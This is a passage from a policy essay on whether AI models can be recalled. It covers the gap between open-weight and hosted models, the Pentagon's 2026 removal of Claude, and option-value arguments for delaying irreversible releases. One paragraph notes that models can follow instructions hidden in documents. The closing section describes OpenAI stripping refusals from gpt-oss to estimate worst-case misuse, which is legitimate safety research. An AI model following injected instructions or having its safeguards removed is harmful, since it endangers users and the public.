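Users of open weights are also safe from mistaken withdrawals like that of Bendectin. The value of this protection depends on what the model can do. Losing the option of a recall matters little if the model can do no great harm, but if it could help someone cause a disaster, being unable to carry out one justified recall may do more harm than all the mistaken recalls would have done.

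People who disagree on many other points accept some version of this distinction. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" in August 2026 and said his company has never advocated banning open weights. Toh and Jain would let anyone download models for learning, but keep the most capable ones behind interfaces where each user is identifiable. Both positions require someone to judge a model's capabilities before publication. That judgement may become outdated, because people can train a published model further or connect it to new tools.

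### How far open models trail hosted ones

How much this matters in practice depends on how close open models come to the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The gap has shrunk. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year. By July the UK's AI Security Institute had found leading open models four to seven months behind, according to Uren. Mozilla later put Chinese open models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

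The newest figures, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), measure how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

Open models seem to lag somewhat further in hacking skills. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI's Barry reports that the best of them, GLM-5.3, performs at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. All these comparisons rely on test scores, and a model can do well on tests without being equally useful in practice.

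The gap is roughly how long people have to prepare after an ability appears in a model that someone can switch off and before it appears in one that nobody can. Mythos 5 came out in June 2026. If it was then at the frontier, and the lag in hacking skills stays at six to seven months, an open model should match it around the turn of the year. Software companies can use those months to find and fix flaws with the hosted model before attackers have an equivalent that no provider monitors.

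### The American debate in 2026

The shrinking gap became a political issue in July, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights on the 27th. One independent index ranked K3 third among all models. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which American companies need a licence to export controlled goods. By September the administration was reportedly also considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare.

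In the industry letter dated 24 July, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and other signatories urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. These are good reasons to have open models, but they do not solve the recall problem, because when outside researchers find a flaw in an open model, only the users who install a corrected version are protected.

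Both sides of the debate have commercial interests. Free models increase demand for Nvidia's chips and the cloud companies' servers, but take customers from companies that sell access to closed models. Uren cites an Axios source close to the administration who said leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open weights every few months. OpenAI's signature on the letter and Amodei's denial suggest the companies' positions are at least more mixed than that.

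Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the more plausible case against Chinese open models is about trade. Bessent had warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". A ban could succeed as trade policy but fail as a safety measure, because the customers American AI companies want to win back are mostly law-abiding businesses that would stop using a banned model, while someone planning a cyberattack would keep using it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also thinks controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

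The administration has meanwhile chosen a lighter approach to safety. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported on 5 August 2026, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that the administration's voluntary review of advanced models would not cover open ones. MacCarthy objects that the reasons for reviewing a closed model apply equally to an open one. They arguably apply more strongly, because the review may be the last chance to stop the release. He also argues that a mandatory review would need a ban on models that fail it. The ban would work best before the developer published the model.

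China's government could restrict the supply of new open-weight models at the source. Uren reported in July that it was considering export controls on them, and he expected highly capable releases to end soon. They had not ended by December, as Raschka's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo shows.

Proposals in the United States have since moved towards protecting open models. In October, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* called for a legal safe harbour for open weights. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to them, citing lower costs for industry (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Later restrictions by Congress could stop new releases and oblige American hosts to remove old ones, but anyone who had already downloaded a model would still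 have it.

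## Removing AI that an organisation depends on: Claude at the Pentagon

An organisation can control every computer that runs an AI model and still find the model hard to remove. A system is embedded once other software, procedures and trained staff depend on it, and removing it then disrupts work that was going well.

The US Department of Defense spent much of 2026 removing Anthropic's Claude models from its networks because of a contract dispute, not a defect. The case is therefore no guide to how much harm a recall of embedded AI would prevent, but it is a good test of how quickly a large organisation can carry one out.

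### From contract dispute to removal order

Anthropic became the first AI company cleared for the Pentagon's classified networks in late 2024, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* In July 2025, Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract. Deutscher (2026), in *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models*, traces its dispute with the Pentagon to that autumn, when the department wanted to add Claude to its internal platform, GenAI.mil. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to build autonomous weapons. The department asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" instead, and Anthropic refused.

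On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company six months to hand over its work to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that on 5 March the Pentagon declared Anthropic and its products a supply chain risk, "effective immediately". No American company had received that label before.

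The government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, although the label suggests that something was wrong with the product. Officials also acknowledged that Anthropic had no access to Claude once it was running in a national security system. The company presumably could not have switched off those copies the way it switched off Fable 5 in June, so the department and its contractors had to remove them.

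In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of two designations, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which rested on a different law, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

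### A deadline that kept moving

American forces used Claude in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's order. They used it mainly to sift and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that in mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start replacing Anthropic's products in those operations.

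Meanwhile, the deadline slipped by about a month. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traces the changes through a series of memos.

| Date of order | Issued by | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth | 27 August |
| 6 March | Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer | 2 September |
| 2 April | Davies | 29 September |
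| 9 July | Air Force Research Laboratory, to its contractors | 1 September |

The orders were also slow to reach the people who had to carry them out. After Davies's April memo, the Air Force took 49 days to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. Another 49 days passed before the laboratory sent its formal notice to contractors, though some had heard earlier. By then 98 of the 180 days had gone. The laboratory gave its contractors only 54 days because it wanted time for paperwork before the department's deadline.

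Small companies started replacing Claude sooner. Ten companies backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures were replacing it in their defence work within about a week of the February order, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. They depended on large defence contracts, so they had a strong reason to hurry.

### Whether Claude is really gone

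On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, estimated that the move was about 90% complete for classified systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that all the work on Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and targeting made by the software company Palantir, had moved "months ago".

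A month later, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude and that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). But the BBC's sources said people were still using Claude in Maven around the end of September.

Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, and Palantir sells the platform, so both men had reasons to describe the move as quick and painless. But they also knew more about it than most outsiders. The accounts may be partly compatible, for example if Palantir had moved the platform's main functions to other models while some users kept older tools that still used Claude. Without an independent check, it is safer to say only that most of the work had moved by early September.

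Michael's figure is also hard to interpret because he did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. At the average pace since February, the remaining 10% would have taken about three more weeks, until early October. That fits Sankar's statement, but the last parts of a migration are usually the hardest. Davies could also exempt mission-critical work for which no viable alternative existed. If she granted any exemptions, Claude may have stayed in use for the work that depended on it most.

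The early forecasts varied widely. Hegseth allowed six months, while Joe Saunders, the chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters in a report carried by Air Force Times that certification could take 12 to 18 months where a new system replaced an existing one. If Sankar was right, the job took at most seven and a half months, which is up to six weeks longer than Hegseth allowed and at least four months less than Saunders estimated.

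Saunders may have been thinking of whole systems, but in many places the department had to replace only the model inside a system it had already approved. The department also had a strong political reason to speed up its reviews. People who like a tool, or earn money by maintaining it, may overestimate how hard it is to remove, and officials who ordered the removal may underestimate it.

### What took the time

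A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". Most of the delay came from the approvals, connected software and habits that had developed around Claude.

Any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes many months. The reviews matter because a hurried replacement could introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. Claude had no fault that needed removing, so a poor replacement would only have made things worse.

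Programmers then had to rebuild whatever they had made with Claude or for it. Maven used many prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Air Force Times reported that one source expected Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Other staff stood to lose the agents they had created to search through large amounts of data. A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, so someone has to test each prompt again.

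Finding every use of Claude was also difficult. Software companies often build on one another's products, so a customer may not know that an application sends requests to Claude. The Air Force Research Laboratory asked contractors to find and report all such uses by 1 August, a month before they had to remove them. Many contractors had to draw up a list of uses first, whereas carmakers can start a recall from an existing list of vehicles.

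Air Force Times reports that some staff were deliberately slow to replace Claude, and that IT specialists were annoyed because they had only recently got military staff comfortable with AI. One contractor complained that Grok, a rival model from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping for a settlement.

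Delay may have been rational, because if the government and Anthropic settled, or a court cancelled the order, anyone who had already rebuilt their tools would have done the work for nothing. A recall for a proven defect would probably meet less resistance of this kind, because users would not expect the product to return unchanged. They might still doubt the evidence, particularly if the product had worked well for them.

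The department's reliance on one model made all these problems worse. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on its classified networks. Michael called this reliance a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any single supplier might fall behind its competitors. The Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. *Palantir CTO says he doesn't regret working with Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Palantir has since put a lot of work into letting customers swap models safely.

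### What the removal cost in working time

Sankar's statement that there was no operational impact may be true of military missions, but staff lost time because of the removal. In the spring, some were using Microsoft Excel to search data by hand, a job Claude had done for them. Developers who had lost Claude Code were frustrated.

By September, opinions of the replacements had improved. Michael said people working with Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. New models had come out in the meantime, so the earlier complaints may still have been right when they were made.

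Another official told Vincent that they could do as much in 20 minutes with Claude at home, on a personal subscription, as in four hours on government systems. The loss of Claude explains at most part of that difference, because the official was complaining mainly about GenAI.mil, which did not allow users to build agents or connect the AI to their email.

In the formula, these losses belong in k, the cost of removal. There is little to put into the rest of the formula because nobody had shown that Claude was causing harm. The government based its case on the risk that Anthropic's restrictions would interfere with military operations in the future.

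### Telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE

The United States has had more trouble removing Chinese equipment from its telephone networks. In 2020 Congress set up a programme to pay smaller telephone companies to remove and replace equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, which officials feared China could use for spying or sabotage. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, runs the programme.

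Congress initially provided $1.9 billion, but the FCC approved costs of $4.98 billion, so it could repay the companies only about 40 cents for each dollar. In 2024 it told Congress that nearly 40% of participants could not finish without more money. Congress authorised the FCC to borrow the missing $3.08 billion that December, more than four years after the programme began.

Each company had a year from its first payment to complete the work and could request six-month extensions. The FCC granted many extensions, and some companies were still replacing equipment in 2025. Companies continued to carry calls on the suspect equipment until they had replaced it.

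Rural telephone companies could buy suitable equipment from Ericsson, Nokia and others, so a lack of substitutes was not the main problem. But crews had to visit thousands of sites, many remote, and keep the old network running while they built the new one. The Pentagon had to replace software, mostly on computers it already had, and its budget was far larger than a rural telephone company's. A rival product therefore makes a quick removal possible but does not guarantee one, because someone also has to pay for the change and do the work.

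### When removal costs more than the harm

Many people worry that society will come to depend on AI so heavily that removing a harmful system will be impractical. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described this problem for technology in general. He argued that a technology is easy to change while it is new, when nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

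A simple example shows how this affects a recall. Suppose a product would spread its harm evenly over ten years, so that p falls by 0.1 a year. The cost of removal, k, is 0.05 at first and rises by 0.1 a year as more work comes to depend on the product. Even if the recall is otherwise perfect, with c and s both equal to 1, after t years it does more good than harm only if:

**1 − 0.1t > 0.05 + 0.1t**

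This is true for the first four and three quarter years, after which people are better off keeping the harmful product. If the product were easier to replace, so that k rose by only 0.03 a year, a recall would remain worthwhile for about 7.3 years. These numbers are invented, but whenever p falls and k keeps rising, a recall eventually does more harm than good.

Claude's removal is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the argument. The department had built Claude into its work on classified networks and was using it in a war, yet it moved most of that work to other models in about seven months. Rival models of similar ability already existed. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the classified networks.

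But this was a fairly easy test. The department had used Claude on classified networks for little more than a year, and its large contract was seven months old when Hegseth gave the order. Kahn told Scientific American that the military's Claude worked more like a chatbot than an agent. It sat on top of existing software and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. An AI system that had run supply lines or air defences for ten years would probably be much harder to remove, because other systems would depend on its actions as well as its summaries.

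Seven months would also be very slow if the model were dangerous. If use fell steadily to zero over that time, the total would equal three and a half months of full use. If the department would otherwise have kept the model for another year, about 29% of the harm from that year would still happen during the removal. The share would be higher if the department left the most heavily used systems until last. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 in an evening, but few customers had come to depend on it.

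In an emergency, the department could switch the model off first and rebuild afterwards, but staff would have to manage without it for weeks or months. Whether that is better than keeping the model on during the rebuild depends on how dangerous the model is and what would stop working without it. A patient with a suspect heart valve has to make a similar choice, weighing the risk that the valve will fracture against the risk of an operation to replace it.

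The dispute may also make some later recalls harder. The appeals court took seriously Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. A buyer who shares this concern will prefer models that the provider cannot switch off. Such a model protects the buyer from the provider's decisions, but if it turns out to have a serious fault, the buyer has to find and remove every copy itself.

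### When every supplier has the same defect

Switching suppliers helps only if the new product does not have the old one's fault. If, as the government conceded in court, Claude was no riskier than other opaque models, then replacing it with them did nothing to reduce whatever risk that opacity posed. In the formula, s would be zero for that risk.

AI models from different companies could share faults because their developers use similar designs and training methods and take much of their training text from the same sources. Some developers also distil their rivals' models, which can pass on faults as well as skills. All current language models can, to some degree, mistake instructions hidden in a document for instructions from the user. An intelligence service that withdrew one model because an enemy had exploited this weakness would find the same weakness in the replacement.

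Shared causes greatly reduce the protection of having several suppliers. Suppose each of four models has a 10% chance of a particular serious flaw. If the flaws arise independently, the chance that all four have it is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. But if half of each model's 10% risk comes from a single cause that affects all four at once, the chance is at least 5%, or 1 in 20. Adding a fifth or sixth supplier would hardly reduce it.

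When carmakers replaced old Takata inflators with new ones of the same type, the new ones were at least safer for some years. Replacing an AI model with another that has the same flaw might not reduce the risk even temporarily.

If all available models share a dangerous fault, the organisation has to either keep using one of them, perhaps with restrictions, or work without AI. A government could order every supplier to withdraw its models, but all users would lose the tool at once. Alternatives such as human staff or older software would become more expensive and take longer to get, just when everyone needed them.

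A replacement can also cause harm by making mistakes that the old model did not. Staff who have used one model for months learn which of its answers need checking. Kahn fears that people will keep looking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model makes different ones. She expects the risk of trusting the machine too much to be slightly higher early in the transition. This part of k is temporary, but even a few unnoticed mistakes in targeting could be fatal.

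### When staff can no longer work without AI

Most users soon had another model after Claude was removed, so the removal did not really test whether the Pentagon could work without AI. The users who went back to Excel still knew how to do the job by hand. An organisation may lose that knowledge if its staff stop practising, or if it hires people who have only ever worked with AI.

There is some evidence that skills can fade quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, experienced doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall, but it suggests that even experts may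 perform worse without AI once they are used to it.

Lost skills make a model harder to remove because money cannot quickly restore them. A department can buy another model within weeks, but it may need years to train an analyst. In the meantime, it has to do less work or do it badly.

Sankar said that 50 people once needed two weeks to plan 1,000 strikes for a single day, and that one person can now do it with AI in four hours. If so, planning that many strikes every day without AI would take 14 teams of 50 working in rotation, or 700 people. Sankar sells the software, so he may be exaggerating the difference, and he did not say how well either method avoids mistakes. But if a force had reassigned most of its planners, the few who remained could not plan strikes without AI as fast as the full staff once did.

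The Pentagon might not need to return to that pace. Losing some speed could even be a benefit, because a slower campaign would give people more time to check each target. But a hospital that relied on AI to read its scans could not simply examine fewer patients, and an electricity grid needs balancing every second. Organisations like these can safely remove a faulty system only if they have another one ready or have kept enough trained staff to take over.

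## How much caution before release irreversibility justifies

The harder a product is to take back, the more reason there is to be sure of it before release. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out when this is true. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. The averages leave out the value of what planners might learn later, which they could use only if the forests were still there.

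### The argument from option value

Applied to the release of a product, the argument has four premises:

1. Nobody yet knows whether the product will do serious harm.
2. Evidence on that question will arrive.
3. Nobody can undo the release.
4. Waiting keeps the choice open, because the product can still go on sale later.

If all four are true, waiting has a benefit that an ordinary comparison of expected gains and losses leaves out. This benefit is option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

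Suppose a product is good with probability 0.9 and bad with probability 0.1. In each of two periods on sale, a good product brings a benefit of 10 and a bad one a loss of 50. Everyone learns which it is after the first period, whether or not the product is on sale. Until then, selling it has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 per period. Once people know and can keep a bad product off the market, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9 per period.

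| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with a perfect recall | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Wait, then release only if good | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Release now, with no recall | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Immediate release is clearly best if a perfect recall is possible. Without one, waiting has the higher expected value, 9 compared with 8, even though the product is probably good and selling it has a positive expected value in both periods.

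Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, define option value as the difference in expected value between waiting with the prospect of learning and waiting without it. Someone who waited and learned nothing would release the product in the second period for an expected 4, so the option value here is 9 − 4 = 5. Waiting gives up the 4 from the first period, which is 1 less than the option value.

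The option value can also be too small to change a decision. Fisher and Hanemann give the example, with partly invented figures, of a tract of Mexican wilderness where a wild relative of maize might help breeders create a crop that needs no annual planting. The expected future benefits are $3.1 billion if people develop the land and $0.76 billion if they preserve it. The option value is $0.33 billion, so development should go ahead now only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by at least that much. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of forests in Costa Rica, where option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary estimates of the forests' value right.

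### How good a recall has to be

Few releases are completely reversible or irreversible. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how much the effects would fade on their own and how much people could reverse them. StarLink maize disappeared partly on its own and partly because people worked to remove it.

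In the example, the expected second-period loss is 0.1 × 50 = 5. If a recall prevents a fraction e of that loss, releasing now is worth 8 + 5e, so it is better than waiting if e is above 0.2. In the terms used for earlier cases, e is roughly reach (c) times permanence (s), minus the harm that removal causes.

A recall that repairs 70% of faulty cars passes this test easily. For an open-weight model, the result depends on which of the earlier estimates of reach applies. Release is worth 12 if harm is spread evenly over all use (a reach of 0.8), but only 8.5 if harm comes mostly from private copies (a reach of 0.1), in which case waiting is better.

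The threshold of 0.2 is low because the product lasts for only one period after people learn the truth. If it would stay in use for n such periods, releasing it early still gains 4, but the recall now fails to prevent an expected loss of 5 × n × (1 − e). Immediate release is better only if:

**5n(1 − e) < 4**

e must be above 0.6 with two later periods and above 0.91 with nine. A long-lived product therefore needs a nearly perfect recall, unless its use or its danger declines over time.

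The choice between releasing and waiting also depends on the size of the possible loss. In the two-period example, if a bad product caused a loss of 40 per period instead of 50, releasing would be better than waiting even with no recall. If it caused a loss of 100, waiting would be better even with a perfect recall, because the first period alone would do more expected harm than good. The quality of the recall affects the choice only when the loss per period is between 45 and 90.

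### What waiting can teach

Fisher and Hanemann assume that evidence will arrive whether or not anyone develops the land, and call this "a very important assumption". The assumption is reasonable for a wild plant, which botanists can study without building on its habitat, but much less so for many products, because rare or slow harms may appear only after large numbers of people have used them.

If people can learn the truth about a product only by using it, waiting leaves them just as uncertain. Waiting is then worth 4, while immediate release is worth 8 even if it cannot be undone. The OECD chapter likewise concludes that delay gains nothing if it cannot reduce people's ignorance.

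Testing usually reveals some faults but not others. If it catches a share r of bad products during the wait, waiting is worth 4 + 5r, which beats irreversible release only when r is above 0.8. If an injury strikes 1 user in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including even one case, so waiting for the trial is worth at most 5.3, less than irreversible release. If the injury strikes 1 user in 1,000, the rule of three puts that chance at about 95%, and the same trial would be worth waiting for.

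Limited use can provide evidence while keeping the larger decision open. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) analyses this for companies considering adopting AI. A company that waits keeps its options but learns nothing about how AI would work in its own organisation. A pilot costs something, but lets the company learn this before it commits.

An AI developer can do something similar by hosting a model first and publishing its weights later. In the example, hosting yields 4 in the first period. The developer then publishes the weights if the model is good and switches it off if it is bad, so the total returns to 13, the same as with a perfect recall.

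That figure assumes that hosting provides the same benefits as publication and reveals the same faults. Either assumption could be wrong, because some users need to run a model on their own computers, and some dangers appear only when people retrain a model or remove its safeguards. If hosting exposes only a share r of bad models, the total is 8 + 5r, which is still better than publishing immediately as long as r is above zero and the benefits in the first period are the same.

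Besides allowing time to learn about the product, a delay can give defenders a head start. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses a mathematical game to compare releasing an AI model to everyone with giving it first to people who defend computer systems, which leaves attackers one generation behind. For each of several model releases, the game was solved with 150 different sets of plausible inputs, and early access for defenders was the better choice in 80% to 95% of them. The share was highest for the largest jump in attacking ability, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. But this advantage would disappear if attackers stole the new model or got an equivalent one elsewhere.

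The timing of a delay also matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when AI developers should pause for a fixed period of safety research. An early pause protects more of later development. Developers may learn more from a later pause if stronger models make the research more productive, and the lessons have less time to become outdated. But they go without the pause's protection until then, and the stronger models they have by that point may be dangerous even during the pause. If research is equally productive at every stage and its lessons last, the early pause is better.

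### When learning does not favour waiting

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, found that the prospect of better information makes people more reluctant to take an irreversible step when the choice is yes or no. When people choose how large a step to take, the same prospect can make them either more reluctant or less.

In one of Epstein's examples, a person divides their wealth between spending now and saving, and will later learn more about how well an investment is likely to pay. Expecting this information gives them a reason to save more, because they can't invest money they have already spent. But the information also improves their prospects on average, which gives them a reason to spend more now. In Epstein's model, people save more when they expect better information if a measure of their risk aversion is below 1, and save less if it is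 above 1.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that the prospect of learning favours caution in most cases and that the exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. A related paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, still accepts that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

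Publishing an AI model's weights is close to a final yes-or-no choice, so Epstein's result supports caution there, provided that waiting brings evidence. His objection matters more for decisions such as how many patients should receive a new implant in its first year. Each operation is hard to reverse, but surgeons can choose any number of patients, and the prospect of learning more does not by itself justify choosing a smaller number.

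### Collingridge's dilemma

The calculations above use known probabilities, which are seldom available for a new technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma: a technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is still easy to change, and change has become "costly and slow" by the time they are clear. He gave the example of the car, whose design would have been easy to alter in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution it would cause. By the time the pollution was obvious decades later, whole economies depended on cars.

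Collingridge thought attempts to predict the effects of new technologies were doomed, so he advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes his definition of such a decision as one where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can put it right at little expense.

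According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options available and preferring many small units to a few large ones. If nobody knows what a correction would cost, he favoured options with low fixed costs, since abandoning them loses less money. He was wary of projects that take a long time to build, need a lot of capital or depend on specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle. By these standards, a hosted AI model is better than published weights, and software that lets customers swap models is better than software that works with only one.

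Such flexibility usually costs money, and Croy objects that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate what it would cost to monitor or correct it. The expense makes sense only if the mistakes are likely to be serious, so some prediction is unavoidable. Croy therefore recommends that developers make some, but not necessarily all, of the available options easy to correct.

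That is sensible when the main worry is ending up with only one inflexible technology. It helps less when a single irreversible release could do great damage, because a safer hosted model would not recall dangerous weights already published.

The dilemma is also less severe for some technologies than others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that a new technology may do harm in familiar ways, as when a new engine emits pollutants that regulators already understand. Nuclear power and civil aviation can fail in ways that are hard to predict, but a small number of competent organisations control them and build in several layers of protection.

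According to the article, the hardest harms to predict include those that work through a newly discovered mechanism, as with CFCs and the ozone layer. Risks are also hard to predict when they depend on how people respond to a technology, or when the technology itself is vaguely defined, as the article says AI is. Some AI risks are still easier to predict than others. Before a model's release, testers can measure how well it finds flaws in software, but they will find it harder to foresee how attached people will become to a chatbot.

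### What delay costs

Delaying a product can do harm as irreversible as releasing it. If a new drug would prevent 2,000 deaths a year, each month of delay results in about 167 deaths that later approval cannot undo. The victims of a harmful drug can be identified, but nobody can say which patients an earlier approval would have saved. Regulators may therefore feel more pressure to avoid approving a bad drug than to avoid delaying a good one.

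The OECD chapter finds the same problem in climate policy. Acting now risks spending money on measures that turn out to be unnecessary, while waiting allows the planet to keep warming. Neither the money nor the old climate can be recovered, so irreversibility alone doesn't determine which choice is better.

In the two-period example, waiting gives up only the expected gains of the first period. If waiting also permanently reduced the later benefit by more than a ninth, it would be worth less than 8, and even an irreversible release would be better. This might happen if patients died before they could receive a treatment, or if a company permanently lost customers to a rival.

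Rivals weaken the case for waiting in another way. Let u be the probability that another developer irreversibly releases an equivalent product during the first period. If that happens, society gets the outcome worth 8 whatever the first developer does. The expected value of waiting is therefore 9 − u, and its advantage over release shrinks from 1 to 1 − u. With u at 0.9, society gains only 0.1 if the first developer waits, while that developer may lose much of its business.

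Each developer can use this reasoning to justify going first, even if they would all prefer that everyone wait. A government can solve the problem for the companies under its authority, but not for those abroad. Waiting is still useful even if a foreign release follows some months later, because defenders gain time to repair their software.

### The burden of proof for blocking a release

Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source software project Drupal, thinks a government should need extraordinary evidence to block the release of an AI model. In *Responsibility follows control*, he proposes requiring clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties, much easier than it already is with existing tools. The government would also need clear evidence that blocking the release would meaningfully reduce the danger, and not just move the model to another country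 or website.

Buytaert accepts that irreversibility is the strongest argument for restricting open weights. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met his first condition, though he expected one eventually would. Until then, he prefers to place duties on whoever controls each stage, including the companies that build models into their products. He compares this with car regulation, in which manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet government standards. The comparison suits hosted models better than published weights, because a carmaker can still recall a dangerous car it has certified.

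His second condition follows from the option-value argument, since a delay is worth its losses only if it prevents harm. But his first condition is stricter than that argument supports, at least for a temporary delay. With the benefits and losses used above and no possibility of a recall, waiting is better whenever the probability that the product is bad exceeds 1/11, or about 9%, which is far from clear evidence of danger. Blocking the product permanently is better than releasing it only if the probability exceeds 1/6, or about 17%, because a permanent block also gives up the later benefits of a product that may be good.

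Both thresholds fall sharply as the possible harm grows. If a bad product caused a loss of 5,000 per period instead of 50, a probability of about 0.1% that the product is bad would justify waiting. A government that insisted on clear evidence of harm before delaying a release would allow some releases whose expected harm far exceeded their expected benefit.

Nobody can reliably tell a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.01%. If officials could stop a release by imagining a terrible enough outcome, they could stop almost anything, including products they disliked for other reasons. Requiring evidence protects developers and users from that kind of abuse and from honest mistakes.

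Procedural rules could provide some of this protection without requiring proof of catastrophe. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights should include the US Constitution's protections for speech, although it is unclear whether weights count as speech. In 1965, the Supreme Court ruled that state film censors had to prove their case, act within a short fixed period and allow a prompt court decision.

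A similar time limit would suit a delay meant to gather evidence. Officials could hold back a model on moderate grounds for suspicion if they said what they expected to learn and by when. If the date passed and no further evidence was likely, more waiting would have no option value, and the decision would depend on whether the expected benefits of release exceeded the expected harm.

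## Safeguards that can do part of a recall's work

### Testing for the worst case

A delay before release helps only if someone uses it to look for dangers. Ordinary safety tests measure how the developer's version of a model behaves, so they may greatly underestimate what people could do with an open-weight model after altering it.

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to estimate the worst case for their misuse. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a misuser with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could adapt a model but not build an equally good one from scratch. They then made versions of the larger gpt-oss model that no longer refused dangerous requests, and trained them to be as good as possible at biology or hacking. OpenAI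 did not release these versions.

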